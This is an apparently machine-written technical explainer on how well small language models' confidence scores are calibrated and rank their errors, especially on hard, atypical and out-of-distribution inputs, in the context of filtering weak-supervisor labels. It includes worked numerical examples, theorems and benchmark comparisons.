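# Calibration of small models on hard and out-of-distribution inputs

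## What calibration measures and what a weak supervisor's confidence is used for

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. If a well-calibrated model gives a thousand answers at 80 percent confidence, about 800 are correct. Engineers have long used confidence scores to decide which answers to accept and which to pass to a person. More recently, researchers have used them to decide which model-generated labels are good enough to train another model on. This use is especially demanding because the model that produces the labels is weaker than the model that learns from them.

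### The filtering pipeline

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as an analogy for a future problem, people supervising models more capable than themselves. A small language model, the weak supervisor, stood in for the person. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on one task) with gold labels, which are labels known to be correct. They then ran it on new examples and trained a much larger model, the strong student, on its answers, called weak labels. The student usually performed better than its supervisor but worse than the same large model trained on gold labels. Papers in this line report the "performance gap recovered", which is the share of the gap between the supervisor and the gold-trained large model that the student closes.

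Errors in the weak labels account for part of the shortfall. Burns and colleagues pointed out that these errors are harder to deal with than uniform noise, because they depend on the example. Random mistakes in one label out of five would be fairly easy for the student to overcome, since they tend to cancel out over many examples, whereas the student learns to misread sarcasm if the supervisor mislabels every sarcastic review.

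A weak supervisor's confidence can be used to filter out the labels most likely to be wrong. The supervisor labels a pool of inputs and gives each label a confidence score, and the strong student trains only on the labels with the highest scores. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, tested this procedure on multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and chess puzzles, using several kinds of score. For the multiple-choice questions, they kept as many labels as the supervisor had got right, up to a cap of 2,000, so below the cap a perfect score would have kept all the correct labels and only those. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) applies the same idea to preference data, where the weak model picks the better of two responses. The confidence score is the gap between its predictions for the two responses, and the strong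 model trains on only the most confident few percent, third or half of the data.

This depends on whether the dropped labels contain the errors. The filter can keep a wrong label that has high confidence or drop a correct label that has low confidence. Uzunoğlu and colleagues gave both failures as reasons to distrust confidence scores taken from a model's outputs. Even when the pool is large, losing correct labels can do harm if they come mostly from difficult inputs, because the student loses the examples it could have learned the most from.

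"Small" here means weaker than the student, so the same model can be a student in one experiment and a supervisor in another. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 in both roles. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) Their smallest supervisor had 0.6 billion parameters and labelled data for students of up to 14 billion. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* used an even smaller supervisor, with 125 million parameters, and a student with 1.3 billion. In most recent studies of language models, the small model has fewer than about 15 billion parameters.

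### Four kinds of confidence score

A model's "confidence" can be any of several quantities, and they do not always agree.

The oldest confidence measure is the class probability. A classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The largest probability is the confidence. A language model answering a multiple-choice question can be scored the same way, with the answer letters as classes. For free-form answers, there is a version called P(True). The model first writes an answer, then receives a second prompt to judge whether that answer is correct by choosing between two options. The score is the probability of the "correct" option divided by the sum of both options' probabilities. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tests P(True)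 on models with 3 billion or more parameters.

Sequence likelihood comes from the writing of the answer itself. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each token has a probability given everything before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer; in practice researchers add the logarithms:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, x)$$

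Here $x$ is the question and $w_1, \dots, w_T$ are the tokens of the answer $y$. The sum tends to be lower for longer answers. If every token has probability 0.9, a three-token answer has a likelihood of 0.73 and a ten-token answer has a likelihood of 0.35. Dividing the sum by $T$ removes this bias, and both answers then score 0.9, the geometric mean of their token probabilities.

Likelihood measures the probability of a particular wording, not the probability that the answer is right. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) had to fit the raw values to a scale from 0 to 1 by cutting off the most extreme 2 percent and stretching the rest. Any calibration figure for such a score partly reflects this rescaling.

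Measuring confidence by agreement across samples requires no access to the model's probabilities. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the output. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines confidence as the majority answer's share of the samples, so if seven of ten answers match, the confidence is 0.7. Longer answers rarely match word for word, so Hobelsberger and colleagues used a second model to judge how similar each pair of answers was in meaning and averaged the results. Sampling repeatedly multiplies the computation by the number of samples. The method also assigns full confidence to a wrong answer that the model repeats every time.

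Finally, the prompt can ask the model for an answer and a stated confidence from 0 to 100. This works through any text interface and adds almost no computation, so Shen (2026) chose it to study eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. But the model generates the number as text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the model's internal probabilities.

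### Calibration and ranking

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the formal condition. Take all inputs on which the model's top probability equals some value $p$. The model is calibrated if a fraction $p$ of those answers are right, and if this holds for every $p$. No finite test set has enough answers at exactly 0.8137 to check this, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by size:

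$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ answers. The choice of bins matters. Shen and Hobelsberger and colleagues used ten bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used a hundred with equal numbers of examples in each, and they warn that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased. A difference of a hundredth or two between papers therefore means little. ECE also has no sign. To know that a model is overconfident, one has to look at whether its mean confidence on a given set of inputs lies above its accuracy there.

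Filtering depends instead on whether right answers have higher confidence scores than wrong ones. The standard measure is the error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a score that carries no information and 1 for a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

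At a given threshold, a filter's coverage is the share of labels it keeps, and its label purity is the share of kept labels that are correct. A stricter threshold lowers coverage, and it also raises purity if the ranking tends to place correct labels above incorrect ones.

A small example shows how these measures come apart. Suppose a weak supervisor labels 200 inputs and uses only two confidence levels.

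| Confidence | Labels | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |

The upper group is overconfident by 0.1 and the lower group is exactly calibrated. Each group holds half the labels, so ECE is half of 0.1, or 0.05. For the AUROC, the 140 right labels and 60 wrong ones form 8,400 pairs. The right label has the higher score in 80 × 40 = 3,200 of them. Another 80 × 20 + 60 × 40 = 4,000 are ties, which count as half each and add 2,000. The AUROC is therefore 5,200 / 8,400, or about 0.62.

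Replacing every 0.9 with 0.8 and leaving every 0.6 unchanged reduces ECE to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.62 because the ranking of the labels is the same. The filter also performs the same before and after the correction. In both cases, dropping the lower group gives a coverage of 0.5 and raises purity from 0.70 to 0.80. The dropped half contains 40 of the 60 errors and 60 correct labels, and the other 20 errors go on to the student.

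Shen proved the general result that rescaling confidence scores with a strictly increasing function $g$ changes neither the available combinations of coverage and purity nor the AUROC. The labels with $g(c)$ above some threshold are exactly the labels with $c$ above a corresponding threshold, so the original and rescaled scores produce exactly the same possible kept sets. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) conclude in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* that rescaling cannot repair a loss of ranking in image classifiers.

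Most recalibration, which adjusts scores after training using some gold labels, is of this kind. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single fitted number. In the example, a temperature of about 1.6 would lower 0.9 to 0.8, but it would also lower 0.6 to 0.56, leaving an ECE of about 0.02. Platt scaling fits a slope and an offset, so it can calibrate both groups. Neither method changes the order in which the filter would drop labels.

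The proof covers only corrections that apply the same function to every score. A correction that lowers confidence only on rare inputs can change how the labels rank by confidence. Ordinary temperature scaling can also change the ranking slightly when there are three or more classes, because the result depends on how the remaining probability is spread. For example, a temperature of 2 lowers the top probability of an input with probabilities of 0.63, 0.185 and 0.185 to 0.48. That puts it below an input with probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and nearly 0, whose top probability stays at 0.50.

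A supervisor can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right labels from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. A supervisor that is right 70 percent of the time and gives every label a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, so filtering by its confidence is no better than filtering at random. Another with the same accuracy might give 0.99 to every right label and 0.98 to every wrong one. Its ECE is about 0.29 with ten equal-width bins, which is very poor, but a threshold between the two values would remove every error.

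Calibration still helps the researcher choose the confidence threshold for keeping labels. When scores are calibrated on the pool, the mean confidence of the kept labels predicts their purity without any gold labels from the kept set. In the example, the uncorrected scores predict a purity of 0.9 for the upper group, while the corrected scores predict the true value of 0.8.

The literature does not always distinguish calibration from ranking. Kapikiran and colleagues describe calibration quality across model sizes and report a "Calibration-AUC", but they computed the error-detection AUROC, so their findings concern ranking. The kind of confidence score matters just as much, so a claim about whether a small model's confidence identifies its errors needs to name the score. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.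 The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 percent while 65 percent of its answers were right, and the AUROC was 0.55, barely above chance. The same model's sequence likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.84. When the researchers collected five answers at once and weighted the stated confidence by agreement among the answers, the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.78. The runs used different numbers of questions, 988 for the single stated score and about 500 for the others, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

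### Hard, atypical and out-of-distribution inputs

Each of these measures is an average over a set of inputs, so a good overall score can hide poor calibration on some of them. Suppose the supervisor gives 1,000 labels, all at confidence 0.8. It is right on 85 percent of the 900 familiar inputs and 35 percent of the 100 unfamiliar ones. Overall accuracy is 80 percent, so ECE is zero. But on the unfamiliar inputs the supervisor is overconfident by 45 percentage points, and these inputs, a tenth of the pool, account for 65 of the 200 errors. Inputs can be difficult in different ways, and evidence about calibration on one kind of difficulty may not apply to another.

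A hard input is one that models of the given capability often get wrong, or one that an independent source rates as difficult. For example, the website Lichess rates the difficulty of its chess puzzles, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues used these ratings to check how difficult the puzzles kept by each filter were.

Atypical inputs are poorly represented in the training data. In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) borrow the idea from psychology, where a dove is a more typical bird than a penguin, and define it using the input's probability under the training distribution. One of their examples is a picture of an origami hog, shown to an image classifier that had seen nothing like it in training. They stress that atypical inputs can also come from within the training distribution. A rare skin cancer in a hospital's own records is one example.

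An input is out-of-distribution when it comes from a different source or population than the data used to train or calibrate the model. Su and colleagues give the example of a biodiversity-monitoring classifier applied to newly catalogued species of a known genus. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, uses a classifier of cats and dogs, for which a fox and a dog breed missing from the training set are both out-of-distribution. The difference between these two inputs matters for weak labels, because the supervisor might label the unfamiliar dog correctly, but neither "cat" nor "dog" is correct for the fox. The textbook also distinguishes inputs far from the training data, which are easy to detect, from near ones, which are easily confused with ordinary inputs.

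Atypical inputs are hard to distinguish from out-of-distribution ones in language models, because outsiders seldom know what the training data contained. Researchers use proxies instead. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the probability that the language model assigns to a prompt. Kapikiran and colleagues describe medical entrance-exam questions as a domain shift, arguing that such knowledge is probably scarce in general training text. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

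Difficulty and rarity often go together. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, describes hard samples, such as blurred, partly hidden or low-resolution pictures, as typically lying in the thin tail of the training distribution. But one can occur without the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates the atypicality of test questions separately from their difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 5. A problem from a mathematical Olympiad gets a 2, since such problems are fairly common in books and online. The sum of a 16-digit and a 17-digit number gets a 3 because almost nobody has written down that particular sum before, though a patient schoolchild could work it out. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that some pictures are difficult for the network even though they are simple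 for people and well represented in the training set.

Inputs that are hard but typical pose a special problem for confidence. TruthfulQA is a set of questions on everyday subjects, written so that common misconceptions lead to wrong answers. Shen found that a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters got 22.4 percent of them right in multiple-choice form, while random guessing would have got about 26 percent. The questions are not unusual, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would be unlikely to flag them. The wrong answers are also familiar, because people often repeat them.

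## Theoretical reasons why confidence can fail on unfamiliar inputs

A model learns from its training data both which answers to give and how confident to be. On inputs unlike that data, it extrapolates its confidence, and theorists have proved that this can go wrong in several ways. It is still unclear how well the assumptions in these proofs fit a small language model that labels data. It also matters whether a result concerns calibration, which a researcher can often correct, or ranking, which the filter depends on.

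### Overconfidence that grows with atypicality

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers that produce a confidence score, multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a logit $z$, and turns the logit into a probability with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that logistic regression is overconfident even when it has far fewer parameters than training examples. Overconfidence therefore doesn't require enough parameters to memorise the training data, which many researchers had blamed. The proof assumes that a true logistic rule generates the labels, so the model has exactly the right form (it is "well specified"). It also assumes that the features follow a normal distribution and that the fitting procedure puts no penalty on large weights. With $d$ features and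 $n$ training examples, the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1, by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues studied how overconfidence varies with atypicality in the same setting, where they measured atypicality as half the squared distance of an input from the centre of the data. They divided the inputs into equally large bands, from most typical to most atypical, and proved that mean overconfidence increases from each band to the next. The proof requires small true weights, a small ratio $d/n$ and a large $n$.

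Suppose, for example, that a model has two features and the true weights are (1, 0), so the second feature is irrelevant. In the training sample, that feature happened to correlate with the labels, so the fitted weights are (1, 0.5).

| Input | Model's logit | True logit | Model's confidence | Chance that its answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| (1, 4) | 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
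| (1, −4) | −1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The model multiplies the 0.5 error in the second weight by the second feature. Near the centre of the data, this adds 0.25 to the logit. At (1, 4) it adds 2, and confidence rises to 0.95 although the true probability is unchanged. At (1, −4) it subtracts 2, so the model picks the less likely class with a confidence of 0.73.

The same error can also make the model too cautious. At (1, −0.5) its confidence is 0.68, while the true probability is again 0.73. But the errors do not cancel out on average, because fitting noise tends to make the weights too large overall, and because inputs with high scores are disproportionately those where the error pushed the score up. If both features follow a standard normal distribution, inputs to which this model gives a logit of $z$ have an average true logit of only $0.8z$.

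The theorem by itself gives no reason to think that a confidence filter would keep the wrong labels. In the proof, the amount of overconfidence depends only on the confidence level, and atypical inputs are more overconfident because their larger features produce more extreme confidence. If this were the only effect, a single correction applied to every score would repair the calibration of all the bands, and the ranking would be sound even without it. However, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found in their experiments that atypical inputs were more overconfident than typical ones at the same confidence, which is worse for a filter.

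The two-feature example suggests how that can happen. The inputs (3, −3.5) and (−1, 4.5) are equally far from the centre, and both get a confidence of 0.78, the same as (1, 0.5). The model's answer has a 95 percent chance of being right on one and a 27 percent chance on the other. The average is 61 percent, compared with 73 percent at (1, 0.5). Far from the centre, inputs with the same score differ more in their true probabilities, and their average accuracy is lower. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) studied logistic regression in a similar setting and described calibration as "only a very partial fix" for its confidence estimates.

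The theorem also depends on the assumption that the true weights are small. This keeps most logits between −1 and 1, where overconfidence increases with confidence. At larger logits, overconfidence eventually falls, because confidence and accuracy both approach 1. In the example, average overconfidence is about 0.03 at a logit of 0.5, about 0.06 at 1.5 and about 0.02 at 4. With larger true weights, the most atypical band might therefore not be the most overconfident. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the increase from band to band, which may be small when there are many features. With 100 independent normal features, the most atypical tenth of inputs begins only 9 percent further from the centre than the median input.

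In this theorem, overconfidence grows with $d/n$, so for a given amount of training data a model with fewer parameters should be less overconfident. That prediction holds only if the model has the right form. A weak supervisor probably doesn't, since it is weak partly because it cannot represent the rule that produces the right answers. Theory of this kind does not cover that case, so the theorem is not a result about small models. Bai and colleagues also note that penalising large weights generally reduces the overconfidence, and they constructed a classifier, with another function in place of $\sigma$, that is underconfident at some confidence levels.

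### High confidence far from the training data

In the example above, confidence rose at (1, 4) because a linear model keeps adding to its logit as a feature grows. Many neural networks behave similarly when the input is far enough from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant.

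The proof takes an input $x$ and multiplies all its features by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions, all with flat sides, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ no longer change. The gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the softmax function turns a growing gap into a confidence that approaches 1. This happens along almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the outer regions. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition.

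Temperature scaling cannot prevent this growth in confidence. If there are two classes and the gap between their logits is $0.1\alpha$, confidence is 0.73 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.993 at $\alpha = 50$. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 5 lowers the second figure to 0.73, but confidence reaches 0.993 again at $\alpha = 250$. A filter that rejects low-confidence answers would reject these inputs last. Unlike the theorem on logistic regression, this result can therefore make the ranking of answers by confidence unreliable, at least if accuracy is poor that far out, though the result itself makes no claim about accuracy.

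Radial basis function networks do not have this problem. They score each class by how similar the input is to stored training points, and the similarity approaches zero as the input moves away from them. Hein and colleagues proved that the network's confidence falls towards $1/K$ far from the data, where $K$ is the number of classes, so its prediction becomes close to uniform. For ReLU networks, they concluded that adjusting the outputs after training would not be enough, so they added noise images to the training data and trained the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes on those images.

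The theorem concerns inputs whose features grow without limit, so it may not apply to the inputs a weak supervisor sees. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no image can be arbitrarily far away, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. Text fits the theorem's conditions even less well, because a language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary and a question cannot be multiplied by 50. The proof also does not cover transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. Their attention layers multiply quantities computed from the input by one another, so their logits are not piecewise linear.

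A question about a rare disease is unfamiliar in a different way, because it is a new combination of mostly ordinary words. The theorem shows that training does not automatically make a network unsure about inputs it has never seen, and that high confidence does not prove an input is familiar. It does not estimate how confident a supervisor will be on the unfamiliar inputs it is likely to receive.

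### Good average calibration with errors concentrated in one group

Confidence can also fail without being extreme, because a model that is well calibrated on average can still be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a weak supervisor gives 1,000 labels, all with a confidence of 0.9.

| Inputs | Labels | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 800 | 780 | 20 | 0.975 |
| Atypical | 200 | 120 | 80 | 0.60 |
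| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 0.90 |

ECE is zero, yet 80 of the 100 errors are on the atypical inputs, which make up a fifth of the pool. No threshold can separate the errors from the correct labels, because every label has the same score.

The supervisor here does not distinguish between the two groups. A researcher who could tell them apart, and had enough gold labels from each, could replace a confidence of 0.9 with 0.975 for the typical inputs and 0.60 for the atypical ones. ECE would stay at zero, while AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.83. Filtering out the atypical group would then raise purity from 90 to 97.5 percent, but it would also discard 120 correct labels on unfamiliar inputs.

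Statisticians have a name for the quantity that separates these two sets of scores. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, developed a way to estimate this "grouping loss" in neural networks. Let $S$ be the confidence score, let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $Q$ be the true probability that the answer to this particular input is right. Let $C$ be the average of $Q$ over all inputs with the same score. The mean squared difference between confidence and correctness then has three parts:

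$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(Q-Y)^2]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

In the example, the total is 0.09. The calibration loss is zero because $S$ and $C$ are both 0.9. If $Q$ is the same for every input in a group, the grouping loss is $0.8 \times 0.075^2 + 0.2 \times 0.3^2 = 0.0225$, and the remaining 0.0675 is uncertainty that no score could remove. A quarter of the total therefore comes from giving different inputs the same score, and calibration measures do not detect any of it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a calibrated cancer-risk score of 0.6, which could be assigned both to a group of patients who all have cancer and to a group in which only a fifth do.

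Recalibration that looks only at the score leaves this loss in place, because inputs with equal scores still have equal scores afterwards.

Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody knows $Q$ for a single input. Perez-Lebel and colleagues took inputs with similar scores and used a decision tree to split them into regions based on the network's internal representations. They fitted the tree on one part of the data and compared the regions' accuracy on the other part. Any difference that remains after correcting for chance and binning is evidence of grouping loss. The method gives a lower bound because it doesn't count differences within a region.

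The researchers applied it to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of objects as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. ConvNeXt Tiny was well calibrated there after isotonic regression, a recalibration method that fits a non-decreasing curve to the scores, but it was still strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on the rest. The researchers found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They saw the same contrast in BART, a language model they had fine-tuned to recognise five topics in questions from a web forum. It had grouping loss on five new topics but showed no sign of it on the five familiar ones.

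This suggests that the problem is worse on unfamiliar inputs, where the ranking matters most for filtering. But the contrast is not conclusive, because a lower bound near zero does not rule out a loss that the tree did not detect.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, looked for the same pattern in Mistral-7B, a small generative model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by agreement across sampled answers. Confidence was close to accuracy overall, but calibration was worse for little-known people than for famous ones. It was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

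The average figures from the same study are smaller. For the birth-date questions, Chen and colleagues estimated a grouping loss of 0.002 and a calibration loss of 0.013. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models with two kinds of confidence score on three kinds of question. In all twelve combinations, calibration loss, which reflects ordinary overconfidence, was larger than the grouping loss added to it. The low grouping-loss estimates could mean that the badly affected groups were small, or that the lower bound missed much of the loss.

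The 1,000-label example violates multicalibration, a stricter requirement that scores be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states, but perfectly calibrated over the two together. Meeting the requirement takes a list of groups and gold labels from each. This is hard for a weak supervisor, since the group with the most errors may be one that nobody thought to list. The 1,000-label example is an extreme case because real scores usually vary within a pool. If they tend to be lower on atypical inputs, a threshold will catch some of the errors.

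### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

A researcher who suspects such a group may not be able to find it without gold labels for the new inputs. A typical project has a labelled set from a familiar source, a large pool of unlabelled new inputs, and the supervisor's answers and scores on all of them. If the pool comes from a different distribution, no amount of such data is enough to determine the supervisor's accuracy on it.

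Suppose a supervisor trained on film reviews labels 1,000 car reviews as positive or negative, each with a confidence of 0.9. In 200 of them the deciding word is "unpredictable", which in a film review usually describes a good plot. The 1,000 reviews could have either of two sets of true labels. In the first set, the word is praise, as it was for films. In the second, it describes the steering, and those 200 reviews have the opposite labels from the first set.

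| | Without "unpredictable" | With "unpredictable" | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Right if the word is praise | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Right if the word is criticism | 720 | 20 | 740 |

The film reviews, the car reviews, the supervisor's answers and its scores are identical in both cases. Any method that uses only these must give the same accuracy estimate in both, so it is wrong by at least 8 percentage points in at least one. A million more unlabeled car reviews would not help. The same reasoning applies to the purity of a filtered set and to the AUROC, because both depend on which labels are right.

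A person reading the reviews would know which case is real, but only by using knowledge about cars. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) stated the general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. An arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new distribution can be identified only when the available data and assumptions determine a single relationship between inputs and labels there. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a geometric version, in which no amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data can determine which of two features a classifier should rely on.

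The way out is an assumption that links the old distribution to the new one. Researchers most often use one of two.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to any given input stays the same. The researcher can then reweight the old gold-labelled examples to match the new pool, counting an example three times if inputs like it are three times as common in the pool as in the old data. This only works if every kind of input in the pool also occurs in the old data. Even then, the estimate may still be unreliable if some kinds are rare in the old data. For example, if 10 of 1,000 gold-labelled examples are of a certain kind, but a fifth of the new pool is, then those ten examples determine a fifth of the estimate.

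Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change but the inputs within each class look the same. A researcher can correct for this by estimating the new proportions from the unlabelled pool and reweighting the old examples by class. This would suit a pool in which negative reviews had only become more common, but not one in which they used new words.

The two assumptions can imply different accuracies for the same unlabelled inputs, and those inputs cannot show which assumption holds. Suppose a clinic diagnoses flu from coughing alone. In the old data, half the patients have flu, and 90 percent of those with flu cough, as do 30 percent of the others. The diagnosis is right for 80 percent of patients, and 60 percent of patients cough. Later, the share who cough rises to 78 percent. If this is label shift, 80 percent of patients now have flu, and accuracy has risen to 86 percent. If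 it is covariate shift, the chance of flu for patients with and without a cough is unchanged, and accuracy has fallen to 78 percent. Garg and colleagues proved that, for inputs that follow two overlapping bell curves, a method that estimates the error correctly under one assumption gets it wrong under the other.

Accuracy estimates can still work in practice, and Garg and colleagues proposed a method themselves. It uses old data with gold labels to find the confidence threshold at which the share of answers below it equals the error rate. It then uses the share of new answers below that threshold as its estimate of the error rate on the new data. Across a range of image and text benchmarks with shifted inputs, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The theorem implies that the method must fail on some shifts. The car reviews would be one, since the method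 gives the same estimate whichever set of labels is true. Even when it works, it estimates how many answers are wrong without identifying which ones.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, extended the argument to prediction sets, which list several plausible labels and aim to include the right one at least, say, 90 percent of the time within every class. Listing every label always meets this target, but the resulting set is useless. They constructed two distributions that agree on all the labelled old data and all the unlabelled new inputs but need different thresholds for adding a label to the set. A method without gold labels from the new distribution can meet the target under both only by making its sets larger than necessary under one of them. They note that the guarantee can still hold under covariate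 shift, label shift or a known limit on how much the distribution has changed.

Without such an assumption, the missing information has to come from gold labels in the new distribution. Han and colleagues calculated that the number of labels needed per class to locate the thresholds to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many labels. Their formula also sets a minimum, which is 42 gold labels per class for two classes, a target of 90 percent and 95 percent certainty that both classes meet it. With fewer labels for a class, their procedure lists that class every time.

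Measuring overall accuracy takes fewer labels. For the car reviews, 100 randomly chosen gold labels would give a standard error of about 3 to 4 percentage points, which is usually enough to tell 90 percent accuracy from 74. Finding that the errors lie in the reviews with "unpredictable" is harder, because only about 20 of those labels would come from that group, and the researcher would first have to think of looking there.

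## Benchmark comparisons of small and large models

Researchers have compared small and large models directly, first in image classification and later in language, because theory does not settle whether small models have worse confidence scores. Most of these studies measured calibration, and only some measured ranking, which matters more for a filter.

### Image classifiers

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) found that larger image networks were worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 5-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Within one type of network, expected calibration error (ECE) grew substantially with both depth and width.

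Their explanation is based on the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. A large network eventually classifies nearly all of its training pictures correctly. Further training then makes it more confident, because that still lowers the loss. In one run, while the network was already overfitting the loss, its error rate on test pictures fell from 29 to 27 percent, but its probabilities became less accurate.

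Four years later, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that the trend was now very small. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the larger members of most families still had slightly higher ECE. But when the researchers blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted the photographs, the order reversed in most families, because the small models' calibration deteriorated faster. The type of network also affected calibration, and size did not explain the differences between families.

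In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 networks with 3 million to 600 million parameters and tested them on images from a new source, such as sketches after training on photographs and paintings. Larger networks again tended to be more accurate and better calibrated, except in the VGG and MLP-Mixer families.

Both groups warn that accuracy can distort a comparison of ECE. Naganuma and colleagues point out that a model that guesses at random can have a low ECE, since its confidence only needs to be as low as its accuracy. Minderer and colleagues describe an opposite bias, which makes less accurate models look worse calibrated. Suppose a bin holds 25 answers from a perfectly calibrated model. Chance alone produces an average gap between measured accuracy and confidence of about 0.08 if the true accuracy in the bin is 0.5,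 but only about 0.035 if it is 0.95. The effect grows as the bins get smaller. In one family of networks, Minderer and colleagues could make the relationship between accuracy and ECE positive or negative only by changing the number of bins.

They also asked which of two models to prefer if one is more accurate and the other is better calibrated. In their example, the larger network's error rate was 8 percentage points lower and its ECE was 0.009 higher. They let each model decline to answer when its confidence was low, and assigned a penalty to every error and every refusal. The larger model had a lower total penalty at all refusal rates up to 70 percent. Small differences in calibration therefore matter little for a filter if one supervisor is clearly more accurate.

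### Answer probabilities in larger language models

Early evidence suggested that larger language models were better calibrated. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Most of the tests used base models, which are trained only to predict text. The researchers gave them multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, and used the probability of each answer letter as the confidence score. ECE fell as model size increased, and also when the prompt contained a few worked examples. Larger models were also better at judging their own free-form answers with P(True).

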